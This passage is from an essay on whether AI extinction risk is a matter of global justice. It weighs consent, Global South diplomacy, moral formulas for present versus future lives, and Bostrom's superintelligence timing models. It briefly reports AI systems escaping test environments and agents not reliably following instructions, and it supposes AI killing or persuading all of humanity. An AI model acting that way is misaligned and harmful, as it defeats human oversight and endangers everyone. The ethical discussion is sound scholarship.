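Abungu and colleagues concede that most domestic measures would achieve little, because people can get around a national ban with a VPN and the data centres that run a foreign system may be outside the country's jurisdiction. They recommend that governments appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western states.

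An earlier paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), is more optimistic. It argues that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could influence whether AI causes a global catastrophe. A country that hosts large data centres can set conditions on what companies train there. This approach was more promising in 2023 than it is now, since countries other than the United States and China have, in total, only a tenth of the computing power in the largest clusters.

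Labour policy is another option. Companies pay workers in poorer countries to rate AI models' answers, and governments could raise those workers' minimum wage or tax the contractors who hire them. That would improve the workers' lives and make dangerous systems costlier to build. The paper acknowledges that leading companies might pay the extra cost. They could also move the work to a cheaper country, so several governments would need to act together.

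Countries could also regulate people who adapt models that others have released openly. One technique cut the memory needed to adapt a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, so a single processor could do it. The paper proposes that developers who adapt the most advanced models should assess the risks and report them to the government. This may be the most useful of the technical proposals, because open models keep improving and, as the United Nations panel notes, their makers can't monitor how people use them. But it gives poorer countries influence only because their own developers might add to the danger.

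Diplomacy has a better record. During the AIDS crisis, African countries and their allies pushed the World Trade Organization to confirm in 2001 that governments could authorise cheap copies of patented medicines. In Paris in 2015, India helped keep differentiated responsibilities in the climate agreement. In both cases, however, poorer countries won freedom from a rule that would have restricted them, whereas to make AI safer they would have to impose rules on the world's strongest countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer precedent. Non-aligned states pressed for decades for a fairer bargain under it, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

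Abungu, Malonza and Adan call preventing an AI catastrophe one of several problems that humanity has to solve for people alive now and in the future. They don't claim that it is obviously the most important one. Their position is more modest than the one the critics attack, and it leaves open how much money and effort the problem should get.

### Imposing a risk without consent

The view that AI catastrophe is a matter of justice relies on a moral claim about consent. The simplest version of that claim, that nobody may expose other people to a chance of death unless they agree, is far too strict. Drivers slightly endanger pedestrians and aircraft endanger the people beneath them, so nobody could drive or fly if everyone at risk had a veto.

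The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more workable rule, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian bears the risk from other people's cars and in return gets ambulances, deliveries and the freedom to drive. But if a mine poisons the water of a village downstream and all the profits go elsewhere, the villagers get nothing in return, and the mine wrongs them even if the added risk to each is small.

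Under this rule, the unequal distribution of AI's gains is part of what makes the risk unjust. Imposing the same risk would wrong people less if everyone stood to benefit. The size of the risk still matters, because no plausible share of the profits would make up for a very high chance of death. If LeCun is right that AI poses no threat of extinction, then extinction risk gives no more reason to require consent for developing AI than for aviation.

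Suppose AI companies tried to pay for the risk. They would have to do it in advance, since nobody can compensate the dead. The $7 million that Shulman and Thornley use as the value of a statistical life gives a rough idea of the price:

- For a 1% chance of death, each person would be owed $70,000. Paying all 8.1 billion people would cost $567 trillion, which is several times the world's yearly output.
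- For a chance of 1 in 10,000, each person would be owed $700, and the total would be $5.7 trillion.

These sums are probably too low for the larger risk, because the $7 million figure is based on what people will pay to avoid much smaller risks. They also cover only people's own deaths, not the end of humanity.

A worse problem with the method is that poorer people will pay less to avoid a given risk because they have less money. If the figure in some poor country were $140,000, a 1% chance of death would cost only $1,400 per person. A company that gave everyone in the world $2,000 could then say that it had left the citizens of that country better off, though it had badly shortchanged Americans. That claim has some merit, since $2,000 does far more for a person who has little. But the method also makes the poorest people the cheapest to endanger. Using one figure for everybody avoids that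 result, and makes the price far higher than any AI company could pay if the risk is anywhere near 1%.

A vote is an imperfect substitute for unanimous consent to a risk of extinction, because voters may expect very different rewards. A gamble that is worth taking for an American with shares in AI companies could be a bad one for a farmer in Malawi, and Americans can't consent on the farmer's behalf. Voters do have a reason to be careful, since they can't escape the danger in the same way that a town's majority escapes the fumes when it votes to put a polluting factory in the poorest district.

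A global vote would meet this objection, at least for adults, but the result might disappoint people worried about extinction. If most people in poorer countries want powerful AI soon and understand the danger, an argument based on consent counts in favour of building it.

### New Delhi and Geneva

In February 2026 India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The earlier summits had paid much attention to dangers from the most advanced models, but India put economic growth and social inclusion at the centre (The Week, *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

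The final declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) deals with access to computing power, skills, energy use and scientific research. It doesn't contain the words "risk", "safety" or "extinction". It recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" on security. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the text places no binding duty on the countries or companies that build the most powerful systems. It contains nothing like the differentiated responsibilities of the climate treaties.

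The New Delhi Declaration's endorsers include the United States, China, Russia and Britain, so it does not represent the position of the Global South specifically. The published list has 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund, though Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives the total as 91. Only 12 of the listed countries are African. A text that both the United States and China could endorse was unlikely to require much of either.

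Even so, it resembles what Abungu, Malonza and Adan warned about in 2023. They feared that poorer countries would come to see highly capable AI as crucial for development and would then support weak international rules. They found signs of this in Africa, where a 2021 blueprint from Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, called AI a "new factor of production". The declaration also recommends open-source AI to spread the benefits. The United Nations panel sees the appeal, since a country can keep its data at home and no foreign company can cut off its access. But the panel warns that users can remove the safeguards from such models, so on this point wider access conflicts with safety.

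Danger received more attention at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations held in Geneva in July. One of its four themes was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" (United Nations, 2026). The scientific panel that reported to governments there had concluded that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophe. At the launch of the panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait, saying that the further AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have in the outcome (United Nations, 2026).

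Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But the recurring themes listed in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* are the gaps between countries, infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation, and do not include losing control of AI.

Organisations that speak for poorer countries disagree about what justice requires. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. The centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, worries that these countries will depend on foreign AI systems, including some that companies have trained on their data. It agrees with Abungu and colleagues that a handful of large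 economies can't decide the rules alone, but its first concern is development.

Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries went further in a joint statement before the Geneva meeting, asking governments to redress injustices in how companies develop AI now, the Third World Network reported. According to CADE, they also demanded a "CERN for AI", a publicly owned computing facility named after the European physics laboratory and open to researchers from developing countries. The facility could make AI safer if countries supervised it jointly and used it to replace private development. If it only added another competitor, poorer countries would share in creating the risk. Singh and Vale go further still in rejecting the extinction frame, because they hold that the Global South already faces dangers of the same magnitude.

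### What people in poorer countries think of AI

Abungu and colleagues cite several surveys suggesting that people in poorer countries are generally more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, citizens of developing countries were significantly more optimistic about AI's effect on their lives and trusted it more. A 2023 study by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues found more trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in Global North countries. Fear of some of the risks did not seem to reduce people's excitement. In Brazil, people's trust in AI was much higher than their understanding of it. In 2024 the Edelman Trust Institute reported that trust in technology was higher in developing countries and had declined in the United States and Britain.

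These results predate the AI agents and the escapes from test environments that have since alarmed many experts. Brazil, China, India and South Africa are also large middle-income countries with technology industries, so their citizens' views can't be taken as those of people in Chad or Haiti. And trusting an AI system to give good answers is different from accepting a chance that a later one will kill you.

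Abungu and colleagues treat this trust as a weakness that AI could exploit. They have a point, because people can't consent to a danger that nobody has explained to them. But it would be wrong to set aside what people in poorer countries say whenever they are more hopeful than safety researchers, because that would invite the same complaint that only some people's knowledge counts. A survey designed to test consent would describe the possible gains, who was likely to receive them, and the chance of catastrophe, then ask whether people would take the risk on those terms.

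## How to weigh deaths now against lost future lives

Money spent on preventing extinction could instead save lives now, so a foundation, a parliament or a world electorate would have to weigh preventing deaths today against slightly reducing the chance of extinction. They could make this comparison with a short formula, and most of the moral disagreement is about what to put into it.

### A worked example

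Suppose a donor has $50 million. Malaria nets, at about $5,000 per life, would save 10,000 poor people. Research on AI safety would instead lower the chance of human extinction by some amount, d. The two are equally good when

d = (n × p) ÷ (N × a + F × f)

The numerator is the good done by the nets, which save n people who each count for p. The denominator is what extinction would destroy. N people are alive now and count for a on average, and F future people, who each count for f, will live only if humanity survives. The donor should choose the research if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than d, and the nets if by less.

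The table uses 10,000 people saved and a world population of 8.2 billion. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Who counts, and for how much | d |
|---|---|
| People alive now, all equally | 1.2 in a million |
| People alive now, with each poor life counting 3 and the average life 1.5 | 2.4 in a million |
| People alive now and 25 billion future people, all equally | 0.3 in a million |
| People alive now and 100 billion future people, all equally | 0.09 in a million |
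| People alive now and 10¹⁶ future people, all equally | 1 in a trillion |

The weights in the second row are for a world where a quarter of people are poor and count 3 each, while everyone else counts 1. The 25 billion figure is the middle of the demographers' range for future births if birth rates settle at a low level. Thorstad's model gives about 100 billion if each century has a billion lives, as Bostrom supposed, and a 1% risk of extinction. Bostrom's own figure for a billion more years on Earth is 10¹⁶. Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good* mentions much larger estimates, one of 625 quadrillion future births and one by Bostrom of well over 10⁴⁶ people if digital people count.

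Giving poor people's lives three times the weight only doubles d, because extinction would kill poor people too. Counting 10¹⁶ future lives divides d by more than a million. Even if each future life counted for a hundredth of a present one, d would be only 1 in 10 billion, and it would come close to the first row's value only if a future life counted for well under a millionth of a present one. Counting years of life instead of lives raises the first row's value only to about 1.8 in a million, if the nets mostly save young children with 60 years ahead of them and the average person alive has 40.

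Nobody can measure a research grant's effect on extinction risk with anything like this precision. A donor who accepts the last row will therefore favour almost any plausible project against extinction over malaria nets. One who accepts the first row needs some evidence that the project works, though perhaps not much. If the chance of extinction from AI is 1%, the $50 million would have to remove about 1/8,200 of that risk.

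### What would be bad about extinction

The value of f depends partly on whether extinction would be bad for any reason besides the deaths. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) separates the process of dying out from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but philosophers disagree about whether the absence of people afterwards would make extinction worse.

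On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. Further-loss views add the loss of whatever humanity would otherwise have had or done. Pro-extinctionists think an empty world would be better than one with people in it. An AI system could cause extinction by killing everyone or by persuading everyone, through honest argument, to have no children. On equivalence views, extinction by persuasion is bad only if the process itself is bad, while on further-loss views the lost future makes both cases worse.

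| | AI kills everyone | AI persuades everyone to have no children | Effect on the bottom of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views | Terrible, because of the deaths and suffering | Not bad | Adds nothing |
| Further-loss views | Terrible, and the lost future makes it worse | Very bad | Adds something, perhaps a huge amount |
| Pro-extinctionist views | The killing is terrible, but the empty world is an improvement | Good | Subtracts something |

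Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and doubts the usual arguments that AI will kill everyone, but still thinks people have very strong reasons to prevent such a catastrophe. It might also involve a kind of suffering that other disasters do not, because people could no longer comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world. An equivalence view therefore sets f at zero but can still treat extinction as a serious concern.

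Further-loss views don't all appeal to the trillions of people who might live in the future. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference is that others will outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the number of happy lives still to come, but others want to conserve humanity itself, as one might a great work of art. Torres also lists unfinished projects, such as a complete theory of the universe, and the possibility that humans are the only moral agents anywhere.

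Losses like these don't grow with every extra person, so they don't lead to astronomical numbers. If someone judged the end of all art, science and friendship to be as bad as another 8.2 billion deaths, d would halve, from 1.2 to 0.6 in a million. A person can therefore believe that extinction would be far worse than the deaths it caused without setting d anywhere near 1 in a trillion.

Pro-extinctionists such as the philosopher David Benatar believe that coming into existence is always a harm. If the harm avoided by extinction were large enough to outweigh 8.2 billion deaths, the formula would imply that no reduction in the risk was worth paying for. But most pro-extinctionists, including Benatar, think that killing people to end humanity is wrong in itself, even if it would prevent more harm than it caused, so the formula misrepresents their view.

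Torres also notes that Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even ones that aren't biological. Suppose AI systems killed everyone and then led long and happy lives. If those systems counted as humanity's descendants, this would not be human extinction in Greaves and MacAskill's sense, and someone who cared only about the number of good lives might think that most of the 10¹⁶ future lives had been preserved. People who count only those alive now would be more alarmed than people who count everyone, because all 8.2 billion people alive now would have died.

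### Whether an unlived life is a loss to anyone

Most of the 10¹⁶ people will never exist if humanity dies out, so it is hard to say who would suffer the loss. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years but can then have no children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends with them. On a strict person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, so nothing bad has happened. Parfit thought this deeply mistaken, given what later generations might have achieved in a million or a billion years.

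His main argument against the strict view is the non-identity problem. Clare can conceive a child now who will have a good life but die of a disease at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. Yet if she doesn't, nobody is worse off, because the first child has a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed.

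Whole societies can be in Clare's position. Parfit imagines a community that chooses a cheap energy policy, which causes floods and heat waves centuries later. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few centuries everyone alive is someone who would not have existed under the cleaner policy. The strict view therefore implies that the choice was no worse for those who die in the floods. Parfit concludes that it is still wrong, and just as wrong as if the victims would have existed either way. Others hold a "two-tier" view, on which there is still a reason to protect such people, but a weaker one.

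The argument works well against anyone who uses a person-affecting view to dismiss the later victims of climate change. It is less useful to those who prioritize preventing extinction, because Clare will have one child whatever she decides and her choice affects which person will exist, while extinction affects how many people will exist. Someone can believe that future people, if there are any, should have good lives without believing that there ought to be more of them. Parfit said that choices affecting the number of people raise the hardest questions.

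In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a position of this kind. The position keeps the "procreation asymmetry", the common belief that a child's likely misery is a reason not to have the child, but its likely happiness is no reason to have it. Pummer argues that people can still have a duty to bring about good lives with less suffering instead of good lives with more. A crude version of the asymmetry would make extinction look attractive, since any long future will contain some miserable lives and the happy ones wouldn't count in favour of that future. Pummer claims to avoid the implausible forms of that conclusion.

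Simply ignoring people who might not exist has another cost, which the legal scholar Matthew Adler illustrates with three people's levels of well-being. Adler (2009), in *Future Generations*, compares these outcomes:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Jane | never exists | 1 | 4 |
| Sally | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose we leave Jane out of any comparison with X, because she doesn't exist in X. Then Y is better than X, since Henry has 6 instead of 5. Z is better than Y, since Jane gains 3 and Henry loses only 2. It should follow that Z is better than X. But with Jane left out again, X is better than Z, since Henry has 5 instead of 4, so the ranking is circular and can't guide a choice.

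To avoid this problem, Adler tentatively treats non-existence as a well-being of zero. If a well-informed, self-interested person would rather live Jane's life than not exist, then her life is better than zero, and never existing is worse for her. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since if she never exists, there is no Jane for it to be worse for.

Counting possible people fully also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. If the excellent lives are at level 100 and the poor ones at level 1, the second population must be just over a hundred times as large for a utilitarian to judge it better, but only just over ten times as large for a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's well-being. As Adler shows, extra weight for the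 worse off makes the repugnant conclusion easier to reach, because spreading the same well-being over more people counts as an improvement. Using the average instead of the total avoids the conclusion, but then adding people with miserable lives can count as an improvement if the existing people are even more miserable.

So it is uncomfortable to set f at either zero or one. Parfit hoped to find a principle that explained Clare's duty and avoided the repugnant conclusion, and was still working on it when he died. Because the debate is unsettled, a critic who gives no weight to future people and a longtermist who gives them full weight both hold respectable positions. That is a good reason not to let either assumption decide the whole budget.

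### Where priority to the worst off leads

Prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, so whether it favours today's poor depends partly on how well off future people will be. If economic growth continues, most of them will be better off than someone who now lives on two dollars a day, and a given benefit to them will matter less. The same benefit will matter more if war, a ruined climate or a permanent dictatorship makes their lives worse. Adler argues that when the same people will exist whatever anyone does, their well-being should not count for less because they are born later.

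Prioritarianism is more awkward to apply to people who may never exist. If non-existence counts as zero, creating a person at level 49 adds 7 on the square-root scale, while giving the same 49 units to a poor person already at level 9 adds only about 4.6. A prioritarian who counts possible people this way would rather create a happy person than give an equally large benefit to a poor one, which is nearly the opposite of what critics of longtermism want.

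Prioritarians can avoid this result by applying the extra weight only when the same people exist in every outcome, as Parfit did. But it is hard to explain why the poor should have priority in every choice except those that affect who is born. In *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, Nebel sketches an alternative, "person-affecting prioritarianism", for choices in which different people might exist. Philosophers haven't agreed on any of these answers, so a critic who uses prioritarianism to argue against work on extinction risk must first choose a version of it.

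Even among people alive now, the weight of 3 in the worked example needs a defence. On Adler's account, a person's claim is stronger if they are worse off or stand to gain more. A poor person may gain less well-being from surviving, because the years ahead are harder. Suppose a poor person's lifetime well-being is 4 if they die today and 16 if they live, while a rich person's is 25 or 64. A mild prioritarian who takes the square root of each total would count a gain of 2 for the poor person and 3 for the rich person, and so would save the rich person.

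Most people who care about justice would reject that answer, and they can avoid it by treating survival as an equal benefit for everyone. If both people gained 12 units from survival, saving the poor person would add 2 and saving the rich one about 1.1, so the poor life would count nearly twice as much. A ratio of 3 to 1 requires a stronger preference for the worse off or a wider gap between the two people. Giving the poor life more weight is reasonable, but it depends as much on the belief that lives are equally valuable to the people living them as on prioritarianism.

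Concern for the worst off can also count against creating future people. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues that it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of extreme suffering for someone else's "pure benefit", meaning a benefit that doesn't relieve anything bad. For example, slightly endangering pedestrians by driving fast may be justified to get an injured person to hospital, but not to heighten a passenger's pleasure. The happiness of a newly created person may be a pure benefit, since nobody was suffering from its absence, and a long future would probably contain people in agony as well as happy ones.

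Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least not increase it. That would favour preventing wars, for example, over building shelters whose only purpose is to continue the species. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, a view few people share, but the argument about risk doesn't depend on it. The argument also applies only to future people. Saving people alive now from being killed isn't a pure benefit, so the argument doesn't change N in the formula.

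### Tiny chances against severe claims

Some philosophers object to the formula itself because it adds up benefits to different people. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) gives the example of a train that will run over an unconscious man unless a bystander stops it, which would make the passengers late. However many passengers there are, it seems wrong to let the man die for their convenience. No one suffers the sum of the delays, so the passengers' small complaints don't combine into one that could outweigh the man's.

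On a fully non-aggregative view, one should help whoever has the strongest individual claim. Partly aggregative views allow smaller claims to be added together, but only when they are serious enough compared with the larger one. On these views, ten people facing paralysis can outweigh one facing death, but no number of people with headaches can. Contractualism, the theory that an act is right if the agent can justify it to each affected person, usually leads to one of these positions. Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

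Curran's test case closely resembles the worked example. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people. The research would cut each citizen's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million, which saves 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. But each patient faces near-certain death without the treatment, while each citizen faces only a 1 in a million chance of death without the research.

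Curran decides whether such small chances should count against the patients' deaths by asking what people may refuse to do for each other. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking across the road. If he crosses to help, a car he can't see has a very small chance of killing him, but he would still be wrong to stay where he is. A claim based on a tiny risk of death is therefore too weak to compete with the claim of a child who will probably die, and Curran infers that 100 million such weak claims can't compete with it either.

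One can also look at outcomes instead of each person's chances. If the citizens' risks were independent, like the risks of car accidents, Arthur could expect his donation to save about 50 of them, and he could justify his choice to the patients by pointing to those lives. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or nobody. Arthur is almost certain that the research will save no one, so he can't truthfully tell the patients that he is letting them die to save more people.

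An opponent might suggest counting the citizens' possible deaths at full severity first, and only then discounting them for improbability. Curran replies with the example of a flight path over an island where one person lives. The route would save many travellers a great deal of time, at a tiny risk that a plane falls on the islander. Counting the islander's death at full severity from the start would imply that no amount of convenience could justify the flights, which hardly anyone believes.

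In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, Heikkinen (2022) imagines that Sarah can use $1 million either to give cash to about a thousand very poor households through the charity GiveDirectly or to support AI research that has a very small chance of improving the lives of an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible anti-aggregative views favour the cash. Being brought into existence may benefit a person, but plausibly less than escaping extreme poverty does. If so, even if Sarah could guarantee a future for trillions of people, each of them would have a weaker claim to her help than someone in extreme poverty, and anti-aggregative views give priority to stronger claims over many weaker ones.

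This is a better justice argument than the claim that future people don't matter, because Heikkinen grants that they do. But Heikkinen concedes in a footnote that a plausible version of the view can't give identified people absolute priority, since that would mean sacrificing any number of unknown people to save one known person. Heikkinen therefore assumes that the research isn't overwhelmingly better than the cash in expected value. Many longtermists think it is, and they would say that Sarah's case doesn't affect their argument.

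Defenders can also reply that extinction would kill everyone, so each of the 8.2 billion people alive has a claim against death rather than a minor harm like a headache. That is true, but Curran's example already accounts for it. Arthur's citizens also face death, and their claims are weak because his donation only slightly reduces the danger. In the worked example, research at the break-even point lowers each living person's chance of dying by 1.2 in a million. Harry would have to accept a risk of that size to save the child.

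The reply gets stronger as the reduction in risk grows. Shulman and Thornley's package of precautions would lower everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by up to about 1 in 1,000. It is much less clear that Harry would have to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death to save a stranger, and he might reasonably refuse a 1 in 20 chance. Curran argues that even a large danger doesn't strengthen the reply, because people can do so little about the very far future. That is persuasive about the year 5000, but much less so if the danger comes from AI systems that companies will build in the next few years.

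Malaria nets also pose a difficulty for the critics, because they don't rescue identified people. If a net costs $5 and $5,000 worth of nets saves one life, each net lowers its user's chance of death by about 1 in 1,000. The donor can be fairly sure of saving 10,000 people but will never know which ones. A child's claim to a net is still about 800 times stronger than anyone's claim to the AI research, so Curran's argument favours the nets. But the argument is weaker than it would be if the choice were between a dying patient and a statistical life, and a hospital patient would have a stronger claim than the child or anyone the research might save.

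It also matters whether choices are judged one at a time or as a series. Justice Everywhere's *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* presents the objection that prioritizing the far future once may harm nobody, while doing so repeatedly may seriously harm people alive now. It compares this to a law that doesn't mention a minority but slowly moves resources away from it. The same reasoning can also support AI safety funding, since one grant may do almost nothing for any particular person, while a thousand might give everyone a real chance of escaping death. Anyone who judges choices as a series has to do so for both causes.

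Curran acknowledges that anti-aggregative views also have a practical problem, since they seem to rule out much ordinary disaster prevention, such as flood defences that will probably never be needed, whenever the money could save a few people for certain. Curran still thinks that letting the man on the track die is wrong and that guarding against catastrophes is permissible, but suspects that no theory can consistently support both judgments. Someone in that position might sensibly split the money between saving people now and preventing catastrophes.

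### Putting a price on deaths in different countries

Economists often replace the moral weights in the formula with the value of a statistical life. That value depends on what people can afford to pay for safety, so it might be $7 million for an American and $140,000 for someone in a poor country.

Suppose the value is always a hundred times a person's yearly income. The American then earns $70,000 and the poorer person $1,400. With a world average income of about $14,000, the average value of a statistical life is $1.4 million. Putting those figures into the formula, with no weight on future people, gives

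d = (10,000 × $140,000) ÷ (8.2 billion × $1.4 million) ≈ 0.12 in a million

With these money values, a poor person's death counts for a tenth of an average one. Extinction would kill the rich as well as the poor, so its deaths count at the average value. A cost-benefit analysis that uses these country-specific values will therefore make preventing extinction look ten times better, compared with saving the poor, than one that counts lives equally. Shulman and Thornley avoid this only by leaving deaths in other countries out of their main calculation.

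Equity weights correct the distortion by giving more weight to a dollar when it goes to a poorer person. A simple version assumes that an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person with twice the income. The poorer person in the example has a fiftieth of the American's income, so each of their dollars gets a weight of 50. Their $140,000 becomes $7 million, so every life counts the same and d returns to 1.2 in a million.

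The weights cancel out exactly only because the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income. If it rose faster, the poor would need larger weights to count equally. For example, if it rose with income to the power of 1.5, the poorer person's figure would be about $20,000, and a weight of 50 would bring it up to only $1 million, a seventh of the American's. A prioritarian might think that a weight of 50 is too low even in the proportional case, because it reflects only how much more a dollar does for someone poor and adds nothing for the fact that they are worse off. With the original $140,000 and a weight of 150, the poorer person's life would count three times as much as the American's.

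The low figure is appropriate when a poor country's government is spending its own citizens' taxes and they would rather have food than a very small gain in safety. Using a value of $7 million would lead that government to spend far too much on safety. But this reasoning doesn't apply when a rich donor is paying or a foreign company is creating the danger, because nobody is then asking poor people to give up food for safety.

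## Whether priority to the worst off favours faster AI

Critics usually cite concern for the poor as a reason to spend less on preventing extinction. It can also be a reason to build powerful AI sooner, even if that makes extinction more likely, because people who are badly off now lose most by waiting for the benefits. Bostrom (2026) makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper that counts only people alive now. The paper departs from the perspective of his earlier work, which defined existential risk and supplied the estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives.

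Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die than like the Russian roulette other writers have compared it to. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a well-behaved superintelligence could cure all diseases and make old people young again. If he is right, each year of delay means about 62 million more deaths.

### The simplest model

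Suppose the only choice is to launch superintelligence today or never. The launch kills everyone with probability x. If it succeeds, the yearly death rate falls from m₀ to m₁ and the quality of a year of life rises from q₀ to q₁. At a constant death rate m, a person can expect to live another 1/m years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality, if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀. Rearranged, the condition is

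x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which would give people about 1,400 more years on average. If the quality of life stays the same, the limit on x is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

A much smaller benefit can still justify a large risk. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the highest justifiable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

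Bostrom calls this model incomplete. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned that describing a 97% risk as "acceptable" could be highly misleading, because the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy goes up. It also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

His later models include that option. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime, and the best compromise is a wait of 9.4 years. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the wait to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries that success would add then count for less. If life would also be twice as good after success, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Few people would bet their life on a coin flip to double the time they have left, and adding this kind of risk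 aversion raises the wait to 8.4 years. With a starting risk of 20%, the four waits, in the same order, are 8 months, 2.6 years, zero and 1.1 years.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly until one exists and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before releasing it. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or become a permanent ban.

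### Why the old, the sick and the poor might want to hurry

The best date to launch advanced AI differs from person to person. An old or sick person may not survive a long wait, and someone with a hard life has less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom concludes that people who are "old, sick, poor, downtrodden, miserable" should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date for the world as a whole is also earlier.

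The table applies his formula to hypothetical people to show how much these differences matter. It uses the version with 3% discounting and no risk aversion, and again assumes a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year.

| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Life after success, compared with now | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and comfortable | 60 | Twice as good | 8.4 years |
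| Average | 40 | Twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Poor | 40 | Ten times as good | 4.1 years |
| Old or gravely ill | 10 | Twice as good | 3 months |

Age and illness affect how long a person should wait for the launch far more than poverty does. Even if success would make a poor person's life infinitely better, that person should wait 3.6 years, because they have to survive the launch to benefit from it.

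Bostrom argues that people in poor countries can't wait longer for AI than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The age difference makes the gap in average remaining years of life much narrower, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left.

The effect of priority also depends on who counts as badly off in length of life. If the worst off are those with few years left, priority goes to the old and sick, and the launch should come sooner. If they are those who have lived only a few years so far, priority goes to the young, who can wait. Bostrom rejects this second view with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doesn't think the 10-year-old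 has a stronger claim to it.

Bostrom finds it more plausible to consider the total length of a life. In rich countries this again favours older people, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. In poor countries high infant mortality complicates the pattern, and he says the result isn't obvious without detailed analysis. This part of the argument is therefore least certain in the countries where most of the worst off live.

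The view that least favours faster AI is what Bostrom calls the "full cup", on which about 70 years is a full life and further years add little. On this view, the young have the most to lose from a failed AI launch, and the best time to wait before launching is significantly longer. Bostrom thinks the view is attractive only because old age now tends to bring illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

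That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it is consistent with the view that a person who would otherwise die at 40 has a stronger claim to reach 70 than a 70-year-old has to reach 1,400.

### Two ways to give priority

Bostrom gives extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off now. A prioritarian could instead base that weight on how badly off people would end up. A poor person killed in an AI catastrophe would have had a hard, short life, which is worse than almost anyone's life today.

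In the earlier example, a poor person's lifetime well-being is 4 if they die now and 16 if they live, and a rich person's is 25 or 64. Suppose successful superintelligence would raise the poor person to 64 and the rich person to 100. A planner has to decide how much risk to take for both of them.

| What the planner adds up | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Expected well-being, with both people counting equally | 62% |
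| Expected well-being, with the poor person counting double | 68% |
| The expected square root of each person's final well-being | 55% |

The second and third rows both give priority to the worse off, but they move the limit in opposite directions. Doubling the poor person's weight raises the limit, as Bostrom's argument implies, because that person has more to gain. Taking square roots lowers it, because that makes ending at 4 especially bad. If the gap between the two people were wide enough, even taking square roots would raise the limit. Whether priority to the worst off favours faster AI therefore depends on the kind of priority and on how the gains and losses are spread.

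### Whether the poor would get the benefits

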